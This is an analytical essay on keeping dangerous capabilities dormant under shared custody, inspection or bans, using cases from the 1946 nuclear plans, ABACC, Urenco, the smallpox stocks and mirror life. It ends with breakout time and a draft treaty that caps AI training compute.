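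The timing model for a reconstitution race shows why having a similar plant protects a country better than guards could. Suppose country A needs eight months from seizing a plant to having a bomb, and country B takes a month to respond. If B has a similar plant and also needs eight months, A is the only armed country for 1 + 8 − 8 = 1 month. If B has no plant and needs thirty months, A is alone for 1 + 30 − 8 = 23 months. Guards who held out for two weeks would shorten that by only two weeks. International staff also speed up the response, because a government can hardly expel them from a plant unnoticed.

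The consultants also wanted to slow seizure by designing the plants for safety and keeping stocks of bomb material small. They hoped to "denature" the material to make it useless for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that denaturing is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was.

The choice of hosts was left to later negotiations. It would have been difficult because the reactors would also produce large amounts of energy. A plant might work best near customers for its electricity, but the balance might require it to be somewhere else. A country without a plant would still have depended on friendly countries that had one.

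### What became of the plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version that June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the proposal to spread out the plants but relied mainly on punishment. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

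He argued that there would be no time for debate. Another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months if it seized one of the authority's plants, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch's urgency was reasonable, but his remedy, punishment, was weaker than the one he inherited. Other countries have to agree to go to war to punish a great power, whereas a threatened country can restore the balance just by taking over plants on its own territory. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war, which Security Council rules could not prevent.

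The balance would also have taken years to build. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the Soviet Union could read too, reassured Americans that the United States would have such plants throughout the transition, and so would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. Baruch made the early stages even less attractive to the Soviet Union by beginning with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up anything of similar value. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, violators would face penalties under their own country's laws, and the veto would remain.

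In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan's adoption, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The idea of dividing production between countries survived for a while as a system of quotas. A draft directive to the Soviet delegation in November 1948 dismissed quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

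These negotiations provide little evidence about whether the balance would have worked, because neither government was likely to accept it. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. By mid-1946, the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

### Owners, inspectors and keyholders

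Later arrangements have used three designs, alone or in combination. Under joint ownership, several countries own a plant together and share its output, as the authority's members would have done. Under mutual inspection, each country keeps its own plants but lets the others check them. Under split authorization, no one can use the capability until a set number of keyholders agree.

A simple form of split authorization existed in England between 1959 and 1963, when British crews manned American Thor nuclear missiles. A launch needed two keys, one held by a British officer and one by an American. A larger group of keyholders can choose how many of them must agree. Suppose there are five, each with a 90% chance of being available and willing in a real emergency, and a 10% chance of agreeing to misuse. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

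| Keys needed | Chance of opening in an emergency | Chance of opening for a misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five keys is a weaker compromise than it appears, because real keyholders do not decide independently. If three of them belong to one alliance, the alliance can open the vault without the consent of the other two. Requiring all five keys gives every member a veto, including a member that is breaking the agreement.

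### Seizing or rebuilding

Every form of custody has the same limit. A member that is determined to have the weapon can break into the shared capability, or it can ignore it and build its own. Therefore

longest delay = the shorter of (time to seize the capability and make a weapon) and (time to build one alone).

In the hypothetical example below, a country would need two months to take over and adapt a shared plant, three to make the material, and three to build the device. It would need thirty months to do everything alone.

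| Arrangement | Seize and make a weapon | Build alone | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plant under mutual inspection | 6 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Jointly owned plant on the country's soil | 8 months | 30 months | 8 months |
| The same plant, with locks that take 4 months to get round | 12 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| Jointly owned plant abroad | out of reach | 30 months | 30 months |
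| Plant abroad, after the country's engineers have learned to build one | out of reach | 14 months | 14 months |

A country with a national plant already has possession of it, so it saves the two months that a takeover would require. Better locks help only until seizing the plant takes as long as building a new one. The last row shows how joint ownership can undermine its own purpose if partners who work together on a plant learn how to build another.

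The real delay can be shorter than the delay in the table. If the country has secretly built the device beforehand, it can have a weapon five months instead of eight after seizing the plant on its soil, which is Baruch's point about preparation. Custody can still be worthwhile when the delay is short, provided that the others notice immediately and can respond in kind.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil both developed ways of making fissile material outside international inspection. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil followed in 1987. Their presidents then toured each other's enrichment sites. In 1991 the two countries set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends inspectors from each country to check the other's plants. The IAEA has inspected both countries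 alongside ABACC since 1994.

The two governments still own the plants, and either could turn the inspectors away at any time. ABACC adds almost nothing to the time either country would need to build a bomb, but it makes it much harder to start building one in secret. Both countries also have enrichment technology, so neither would be helpless if the other broke the agreement. The arrangement is more balanced between hosts than most shared-ownership schemes.

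ABACC also came after the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil had cooled. The two governments had settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and both countries were back under civilian rule by 1985. They had not fought a war with each other since the 1850s. ABACC is good evidence that mutual inspection can make an improving relationship more secure, but India and Pakistan, for example, would start from a much worse relationship.

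Openness and secrecy still conflict, even between friendly countries. In 2004 Brazil screened parts of its centrifuges at Resende from IAEA inspectors, saying it had to protect its technology. Its navy also wants a nuclear-powered submarine, and submarine fuel is harder to inspect because its use is a military secret.

### Enrichment companies and fuel banks

Perkovich and Acton call multinational or international ownership of the most sensitive plants the "radical approach", in contrast to gradual improvements in inspection. Part of this approach has existed since 1970, when Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together. Their company, Urenco, has plants in all three countries and the United States, so a partner that seized the plants on its own territory would not gain control of those elsewhere.

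Urenco is also the best-known example of how shared work spreads knowledge. A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the project in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which was not a partner. Urenco's later centrifuge customers have had to accept machines they may not look inside, which protects the technology better but makes it less of a shared possession.

Eurodif, a French-led company, kept its enrichment plant in France and sold shares in the output. Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10% in the 1970s and lent about a billion dollars towards the plant. After the revolution of 1979, Iran and its partners disagreed over money and deliveries, and did not settle until 1991. Iran never received any enriched uranium. The arrangement kept the plant completely out of Iran's reach, but that is also why Iranian officials have cited it ever since as proof that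 they cannot depend on foreign suppliers.

A fuel bank is meant to make new enrichment plants unnecessary without restricting existing ones. The IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan opened in 2019 with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for the full core of one large power reactor. A country in good standing can buy from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons. Kazakhstan would gain little by seizing the uranium, because the country has no plant that could enrich it to weapons grade. The bank is useful insurance against an interrupted delivery, but it doesn't help a government that wants its own plant for prestige or as a hedge. Perkovich and Acton report that many countries without nuclear weapons also tell the nuclear powers they will not accept new discriminatory limits on nuclear technology.

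Proposals for a consortium with Iran are attempts to combine these models. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, offered in 2005 to let foreign companies take part in Iranian enrichment. In spring 2025, shortly before the first strikes on Iran's programme, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a company in which Iran would enrich uranium with Arab neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They could not agree on where to put the plant, because Iran insisted that enrichment continue on its soil and the United States wanted it to end there.

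Both sides had good reasons for their views on where to put the plant. Iran could seize a plant on its own territory, while a plant abroad would be one more foreign supplier that could refuse to deliver. A plant abroad would also delay Iran by less than the thirty months in the invented table, because Iran has built centrifuges for decades and could build them again. The main benefits would be that foreign staff would notice a change and that Iran would lose its civilian excuse for a separate national plant. The Acheson-Lilienthal solution would be to build similar plants in the neighbouring countries as well. That might deter Iran from seizing its own, but it would give three or four countries a latent capability instead of one.

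### A nuclear force without a nation

Some writers have wanted to give an international body finished weapons, so that a violator would immediately face a bomb rather than other countries' capacity to build one. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the punishments Baruch proposed included possible atomic attack. In 1958 the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a United Nations Peace Force without nuclear weapons of its own. The force could obtain them from a separate UN authority if the General Assembly decided that a country had used a nuclear weapon or was about to. Perkovich and Acton also discuss this question when considering how to hedge against cheating after abolition.

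Such a force would fill the gap that most worries critics of weaponless deterrence, the months when only the violator is armed. It could also make national virtual arsenals less necessary. But it needs a commander who can order it to fire, and nobody has found one whom all the great powers would trust.

Under present rules, the Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes to act, with no veto from its five permanent members. Any of the five could break the treaty and then veto the response. Suppose the council excluded the violator from the vote, and each of the other four permanent members had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to a nuclear strike. All four would agree only 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). A violator might gamble on those odds, especially if it had a friend among the four. A lower threshold would make the force more credible, but each great power would then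 have to accept that its rivals could vote to destroy its cities. Giving the decision to a single commander would avoid the vote but would make one unelected officer the most powerful person in the world.

NATO faced a milder version of this problem in the 1960s, when the United States proposed a Multilateral Force of 25 surface ships with 200 nuclear missiles, which the allies would own jointly and staff with crews of mixed nationality. An American destroyer sailed with such a crew for more than a year, and the sailors managed to live and work together. But the allies never agreed on who would control the missiles. The United States wanted to keep its veto, so some Europeans doubted they would gain anything, while others feared giving West Germany any say in the missiles' use. President Johnson let the plan lapse. The NATO countries were allies with a common enemy, whereas a world force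 would have to include the countries it might one day attack.

The weapons would also have to be based somewhere. A host that seized them would have finished bombs within days, so the force would shorten the minimum delay that custody of factories had lengthened. Spreading the weapons among several hosts would restore the balance but would leave those hosts close to being nuclear powers again. Submarines would be harder to seize, though their crews would still have home countries and families. An international force therefore looks less stable than the balance of plants that the consultants proposed in 1946, even though it would react faster.

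### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories then destroyed their samples of the virus, variola, or handed them over. Only two laboratories have declared stocks today: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and VECTOR, a Russian institute near Novosibirsk that once worked for the Soviet biological weapons programme. WHO must approve research with the live virus, and its teams inspect both laboratories every two years.

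This arrangement is inspection of national holdings, because each government physically controls its own collection. Countries have argued at WHO since 1986 about whether to destroy both collections, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, has decided to destroy them and then postponed the destruction.

| Year | Decision of the World Health Assembly |
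|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks in June 1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them for now, with no new date |
| 2007 | Hold a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Reaffirm the earlier decisions, again with no date |
| 2024 | Continue the research |

The World Health Assembly's 2002 resolution *Smallpox eradication* described the retention of smallpox virus stocks as "temporary" and promised a new date for destroying them once the research allowed a consensus, but the assembly has never set one.

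Supporters of retention, led by the United States and Russia, say the world is not ready for smallpox to return. Regulators have approved a few antiviral drugs against it, including tecovirimat and the Russian NIOCH-14. In its report to the 2025 assembly, WHO noted that the related mpox virus had become resistant to tecovirimat in rare cases of long treatment, and that its advisory committee wanted more drugs. The research has also helped against mpox. Between 2022 and 2024, 128 countries reported 124,753 confirmed mpox cases.

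The need for the live virus has narrowed, though. In 2019 the same committee saw no need to keep it for new vaccines beyond studies already approved, and its members disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a brief by the People's Health Movement, which campaigns for the virus's destruction. The committee still considered it necessary for developing antiviral drugs. That work has no set end, so it could justify keeping the virus for decades.

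Campaigners for destruction reply that the laboratories are not free from risk and that, if the virus escaped, vaccine stocks might be too small or might not reach poor countries fairly. Some also distrust the research. In 2005 governments reacted with grave concern to American plans to genetically engineer the virus, according to an older edition of PHM's *Smallpox eradication*. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, argued on legal and moral grounds that once the declared stocks were destroyed, the world could treat anyone who still had the virus as a criminal.

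Inspections of the laboratories in Atlanta and Novosibirsk cannot reveal stocks of variola held elsewhere. In 2014 workers clearing a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s, and tests showed that some of it was still alive. Governments have also suspected one another of keeping secret stocks.

The time needed to rebuild the smallpox virus then changed. News reports in 2017 and a scientific paper in January 2018 said that a Canadian team had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA, without a sample to start from. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, and the researchers wanted to use it for a vaccine, but their work made it much more plausible that someone could do the same with smallpox. Destroying the last samples would previously have put the virus out of reach of everyone without a hidden stock, but a capable laboratory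 might now recreate it.

Both sides can use the fact that the virus can be synthesised. Supporters of keeping the stocks can argue that destroying them would no longer end the danger permanently, so the world needs better drugs and vaccines either way. Campaigners for destruction can argue that synthesis removes an old objection, that science would lose the virus for ever, and that destroying the two collections would still remove two places where an accident or theft could happen.

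Scientists had published complete genetic sequences of two variola strains by the mid-1990s. PHM is therefore probably wrong to suggest that nobody had sequenced the virus by 1996 and that governments could have prevented the problem by destroying it then. WHO accepts that advances in synthesis bring both benefits and risks, and asks countries to write its limits on making and sharing variola DNA into their own safety rules.

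WHO's oversight continued after the United States left the organisation in 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the withdrawal was completed on 22 January, and WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory from 27 April to 1 May. According to WHO (2026), they found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan to deal with smaller points. They had inspected VECTOR the previous November, so both the United States and Russia were still admitting WHO inspectors despite their bad relations.

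The two governments that hold smallpox virus may admit inspectors partly because each knows the other has it too, and shutting inspectors out would invite suspicion without gaining any new advantage. As in the balance of 1946, a second stock can discourage a government from seeking a monopoly. The resemblance ends there, because a second stock cannot stop a leak, and a country that answered an outbreak by releasing its own virus would only spread the disease.

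## Capabilities whose use cannot be undone

Weaponless deterrence depends on other states being able to respond after an attack. If a state breaks a nuclear treaty and destroys a city, other states still have factories, engineers and fissile material, which they can use to punish it or take back what it gained. After the use of some other capabilities, there might be nobody able to respond, or nothing useful the survivors could do. Keeping such a capability dormant may still make sense, but it would not deter others from using theirs.

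### Whether a reply is possible

A reply can deter the first use only if the victims or their allies would still be able to act before the outcome was settled. The reply also has to hurt whoever used the capability, or repair some of the damage, without making things worse for everyone. All of this is possible after a single nuclear bomb, but it might not be after a surprise attack on every rival's weapons plants, which Schelling expected from the first country to rebuild nuclear weapons.

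Self-spreading organisms are harder to counter. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. The rabbits ruined large areas of farmland. In 1950 the government released myxomatosis, a disease that killed most of the rabbits but never eradicated them.

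Vaccines, drugs and quarantine are the useful responses to a human epidemic. A country that wants to be prepared should keep the ability to provide them, and needs a stock of the pathogen only if research on the remedies requires it. The dispute over the smallpox collections is about whether it does.

Self-replicating machines sent into space could be out of reach soon after launch. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described how a civilization might send probes to other galaxies, where they would build copies of themselves and send those further. If one country launches such a machine at half the speed of light, and a rival launches an interceptor ten years later at nine-tenths of the speed of light, the interceptor catches up 22.5 years after the first launch, more than eleven light-years away and well beyond the nearest stars. If the machine travels at nine-tenths of the speed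 of light and the interceptor at 99%, catching up takes 110 years from the first launch. At equal speeds, the interceptor never catches up. A radio signal would always overtake the machines, but it could stop them only if they responded to it.

The rival could also launch its own machines in other directions. This would match the first launch if the two countries are competing for territory. But if the mistake was to start settling space before anyone had decided what the settlements should be like, the rival would be repeating it.

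Opponents can often reverse a seizure of power. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, when troops did not storm the Russian parliament. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian governments tend to weaken when their leaders die and when their people can see freer countries abroad. A totalitarian world government would have no free countries to compete with. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, adds that rulers might entrust their aims to advanced AI, which need not die. Soldiers, courts or foreign countries that the plotters do not control have to stop a permanent seizure before it is complete. A second group planning its own takeover would only add to the danger.

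Governments could still threaten war or prison against anyone who used one of these capabilities. Such threats work best on people who expect to survive and be caught, and who understand what they are doing. They would not have stopped Austin, because he thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

### The value of keeping an option

Another argument for leaving a capability dormant is that people may later learn more about whether to use it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if an action cannot be reversed and better information may arrive later, waiting has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this option value. It is also a reason not to give up a capability for ever, since a civilization that has not settled its aims may later need what it now declines to use.

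The long reflection extends this to humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that even centuries of thought would be worthwhile if the decisions affected everything that came afterwards. But he also writes that a permanent freeze on technology would probably be an existential catastrophe in itself.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that careful thought will show that a capability should be used, in which case using it would bring 100 units of benefit. Using it when it should not be used, or releasing it by accident, would do 300 units of harm. Using it immediately has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 300 = −220, and destroying it has a value of 0. Waiting a century and then using it only if careful thought supports doing so has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 = 20, provided that nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

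Critics doubt that the wait would end in agreement, or end at all. Robin Hanson, an economist, argued in 2021 that only a very strong world government could stop everyone from making irreversible choices for so long, and that such a government might never let the wait end. MacAskill recognises a version of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox, because people might have to make some institutions permanent to keep everything else open. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether there is one right way to reflect, since different procedures might lead to different conclusions. By 2025 MacAskill himself, writing with Fin Moorhouse, thought most people were unlikely to agree on the right aims.

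These objections are stronger against a plan for the whole world than against the modest advice to avoid irreversible steps. But they weaken the case for storing a finished capability, because if people never settle their aims, its owners will keep guarding it without ever deciding whether to use it.

### How the risk accumulates

A small yearly risk becomes a large one if the owners wait long enough. If the yearly chance of theft, leak or misuse is r, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in T years with n holders is

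1 − (1 − r)^(n × T).

| Yearly chance per holder | Holders | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5% | 63% |

Ten holders accumulate as much risk in a century as one holder does in a thousand years. To keep the total risk over a thousand years below 1%, a single holder would have to keep the yearly risk below about one in 100,000. No laboratory or arsenal has existed long enough to demonstrate a yearly risk that low.

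The result is less bleak if custody keeps improving. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the total chance never exceeds about 18%, however long the capability lasts. Some of that improvement would have to come from better technology or a more peaceful world, because people who guard the same thing for a long time are as likely to become careless as careful.

A stolen nuclear bomb might destroy a city, but governments could tighten security afterward. Nobody would have that chance to learn from the first failure if a single release were final.

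Let R be the accumulated chance of disaster if the owners keep the capability, and R′ the chance that remains if they destroy it, since someone else might build it. Let q be the chance that it will prove worth using, B the benefit of having it ready, B′ the benefit of developing it again when the time comes, and L the loss in a disaster. Keeping it is worthwhile if

(1 − R) × q × B − R × L > (1 − R′) × q × B′ − R′ × L.

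If we assume at first that nobody could ever develop the capability again, B′ and R′ in the example above are both zero. Keeping the capability is then better than destroying it only if R is below 6.25% for the century, or about 0.065% a year. At 0.1% a year, R is 9.5% and keeping it is worth about −10, so destroying it is better despite the option value.

Suppose that the civilization could redevelop the capability later, and that the delay would cut the benefit from 100 to 90. Destroying the capability would still leave 0.2 × 90 = 18 of the original 20 units. Leaving aside any accidents during redevelopment, keeping it is better only if R is below about 0.6%, or one in 16,000 a year. The option to redevelop therefore makes the safety requirement for storage about ten times stricter.

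Owners sometimes argue that destroying their stock is pointless because others could build the same thing. That possibility does raise R′, but if others could develop it from scratch, so could the former owners, which also raises B′. If outsiders account for 4 percentage points of the 9.5% in the example, destroying the stock is worth about 5 units, and keeping it is still worth −10.

The case for keeping a capability dormant is strongest when an emergency would leave no time to develop it. A nuclear explosive could help deflect a comet discovered a few months before it hit Earth, and nobody could invent one in that time. That case is weaker with decades of warning. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in 1994 against building a deflection system in advance, because anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Large impacts are so rare that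 they thought misuse might be the greater danger, and telescopes could find most threats early.

### The most optimistic holder decides

Besides theft and accidents, a danger is that the holders may disagree about whether to use the capability yet. If each can act alone, whoever is most in favour makes the decision. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, each holder wants the best for everyone, estimates the value of using the capability, and uses it if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors and are as likely to be too low as too high. If the true value is −1, measured in standard deviations of the errors, a single holder has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the capability is worth using. With N independent holders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^N.

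| Independent holders | Chance that at least one acts by mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 40 | 99.9% |

About forty countries could technically build nuclear weapons in the 1990s. If that many held a dormant capability of this kind, its use would be almost certain in the model, even if each country was well-meaning and usually right. The spread of latent nuclear capability can at least give more countries the means to respond to an attack, but when no response is possible, each additional holder only adds another chance of a mistake.

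Real holders do not judge independently. If they all rely on the same scientific report, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and extra holders add less risk than the table suggests. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that some parties may be unable to act only because they judged the project a bad idea and never developed the means. With this selection effect, the countries that hold a dormant capability would be the more enthusiastic ones.

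Holders can reduce the curse by agreeing to decide together. If five holders follow a majority vote, the chance of a mistaken use falls from 58% to about 3%. The paper also suggests that a holder that cannot consult the others should allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the model, a holder that shares the power to act with three others should proceed only if its estimate of the value of acting is above 1, rather than above zero.

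Requiring every holder's consent, the strictest form of shared custody, creates the opposite problem. If the capability really has a value of +1 and each of four holders can veto its use, there is a 50% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. That risk is worth accepting if a mistaken use is permanent and a mistaken veto only causes delay, but a veto during an emergency can also do permanent harm.

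One objection to this caution is that dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most of his colleagues with access to them probably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also accept that in societies that were too deferential, acting alone may have done more good than harm overall. But releasing an organism is different from leaking a document, because after a leak the public can judge the document and governments can change course.

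### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists argued that people should not develop one such capability, the ability to create mirror life. Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Proteins and DNA can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and known life uses only one form of each. Researchers already make individual mirror molecules, some of them possible medicines, but nobody has made a mirror organism. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) write in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to make one in ten to thirty years.

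The warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), had 38 signatories, including some who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria. Most of the signatories were sceptical of the danger at first. They concluded that immune systems would probably miss much of what they need to detect in mirror bacteria, because they recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Natural predators of bacteria might also have trouble detecting them. The signatories could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

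They also considered keeping such an organism under control and rejected the idea. Accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories. Designers could make the bacteria unable to live outside a laboratory, but someone else could then remove that safeguard fairly easily or copy the whole project. Countermeasures might protect some people or crops, but nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. Retaliating in kind would release more mirror bacteria.

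Adamala and colleagues found that little would be lost by giving up mirror bacteria, because their most likely use is manufacturing mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. They want governments to ban research aimed at creating mirror organisms and block a few of the last steps towards them, while leaving most work on mirror molecules alone. Anyone who tried to create a mirror organism would still face several difficult, expensive and slow stages, so the lead time would stay long for everyone.

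*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. Under weaponless deterrence, a country would instead respond to a suspected violation by starting to build, but a matching mirror-life programme would add a second possible source of the disaster and give the first country no reason to stop. The paper also advises against secrecy, which could start a competition, and recommends that the United States work with China from the beginning.

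The people hardest to restrain would be those who don't believe the warning. Kalra and colleagues expect that anyone who pursued mirror life would probably think the danger was exaggerated or controllable, or imagine that they could keep a biological weapon in check. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse, and punishment does little to prevent it.

### The dissent

Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou who works on mirror molecules, made the main case against early limits in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025). He argues that a mirror organism is too far off to justify them. His group needed nearly four years to make one large piece of a mirror protein, and a living cell has hundreds or thousands of different components, some of which nobody has yet described. He compares a ban now to banning alternating current long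 before cities had electricity. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, and more research might also produce ways to detect and destroy a mirror organism.

Zhu agrees that nobody should create organisms that could endanger health or the environment. His alternative is to treat the first assembly of an ordinary living cell from its natural parts as a checkpoint. Scientists have not yet managed this, and he thinks governments would still have time to make rules after somebody does, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make.

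Others doubt that mirror life is dangerous. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, said in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable or competitive outside controlled conditions. Another expert in the article did not take the threat seriously at all because no one had come close to making mirror life.

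The distance to a mirror cell is a good reason to avoid broad restrictions on chemistry and drug research, which the original warning didn't ask for. It is a weaker reason to leave the creation of the mirror cell itself unrestricted. A checkpoint at the ordinary cell works only if governments can agree on rules and enforce them before anyone can build the mirror version. Adamala and colleagues expect that once scientists can build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, they could use the same approach with mirror parts. Zhu's checkpoint uses natural parts and would come earlier, so he may be right that some time would remain. But Kalra and colleagues see few reliable early warning signs, and laws and treaties take years. Uncertainty about whether the organism would survive also matters less because the only experiment that could settle the question is itself dangerous.

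### The position in 2025 and 2026

Many scientists and some funders have since moved towards stopping the work early. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) report in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that a German government advisory committee on biological safety examined the warning in 2025 and supported its main findings. They contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when governments began to negotiate and gave their owners a strategic advantage. They want public and private funders to refuse to pay for attempts to create mirror bacteria. The Biologist reported in *Danger in the mirror* that several American funders have said they will not support such work.

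Withholding funding could make a real difference. Cuéllar and colleagues think the wait will probably be more than ten years, but that a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might shorten it. A government or a very rich individual could afford that, so a single willing funder could weaken the arrangement.

In July 2026, Ireland reported in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019. Kalra and colleagues wrote the same month that some laboratories had said they aimed to build a mirror cell. Both reports can be true if those laboratories have given up that goal or have not started work on it.

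The remaining disagreement is largely about where to stop. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Mirror Life*, called for international "red lines" well before a mirror organism becomes possible. At a Geneva meeting described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to that science-policy foundation, preferred a few narrow prohibitions to a sweeping framework. A contributor to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, wants to stop much earlier, arguing that criminals and terrorists could not create a mirror organism unless legitimate laboratories had first solved most of the problems. Stopping that early might sacrifice some useful science, but the contributor thinks this sacrifice may be necessary.

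### Stopping before development

Dormant programs differ greatly in how much work they leave a thief. Someone who steals a finished capability has it at once, while someone who steals the records of an unfinished project may still need years of research, a large staff and a lot of money, and each of these gives other people a chance to notice.

Stopping development early also keeps more options open than it seems to. A government can lift a ban if people later decide they need the capability, but nobody can recall an organism that has escaped. Because such a ban can be reconsidered, it is also compatible with Ord's objection to freezing technology for ever.

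It is therefore better not to develop a capability when no response could contain a single release, unless having it ready would be valuable enough to outweigh the accumulated risk of storing it. Mirror bacteria are a clear case on present evidence, because their known uses are modest and other methods can serve them. Defensive research doesn't justify building them either, since Adamala and colleagues think that scientists could study detection and countermeasures without doing so.

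The case for storing a capability is stronger when it already exists, when it is the only remedy for an emergency that would come too quickly to redevelop it, and when very few people could obtain it. Even then, the owners should compare keeping the whole capability with keeping only the parts that take longest to make. For example, a comet defence might need a stored explosive and a rocket, but not a system that could launch them tomorrow.

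## Halted AI development as a latent capability

An agreement to halt AI development would leave the most dangerous systems unbuilt, as a ban on mirror life would, but most of the means of building them would stay in daily use. The usual target is superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at all mental tasks. Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. This takes specialised chips, good algorithms and experienced staff. During a halt, the chips would still run existing models for customers, developers would still have the algorithms, and many of the staff would still work in the industry, so each party would remain months away from resuming development.

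### Breakout time for AI

Writers on AI agreements have borrowed the term breakout time for the time a violator would need to build a superintelligence. Some advocates of a pause would also follow the method of the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, with negotiators choosing a breakout time, perhaps two or three years, and then limiting chips and models so that even a skilled and well-funded team would need that long to build a dangerous system. Negotiators could allow better models if they also allowed fewer chips.

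This method requires estimating how much more training it would take to get from today's models to a superintelligence, which nobody can yet do well. Engineers can make the comparable calculation for uranium, the work needed to enrich it from 60% to 90%. AI progress may also speed up along the way, because better models help researchers build their successors. As a result, an agreement designed to give three years of warning might give only one.

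### The draft treaty of November 2025

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until developers can make it safe. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and either could veto its decisions. The central rule would limit how many arithmetic operations a training run could use.

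| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Declared in advance, approved by American and Chinese inspectors, and limited to listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the proposed maximum. Under the proposal, people could keep using such models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

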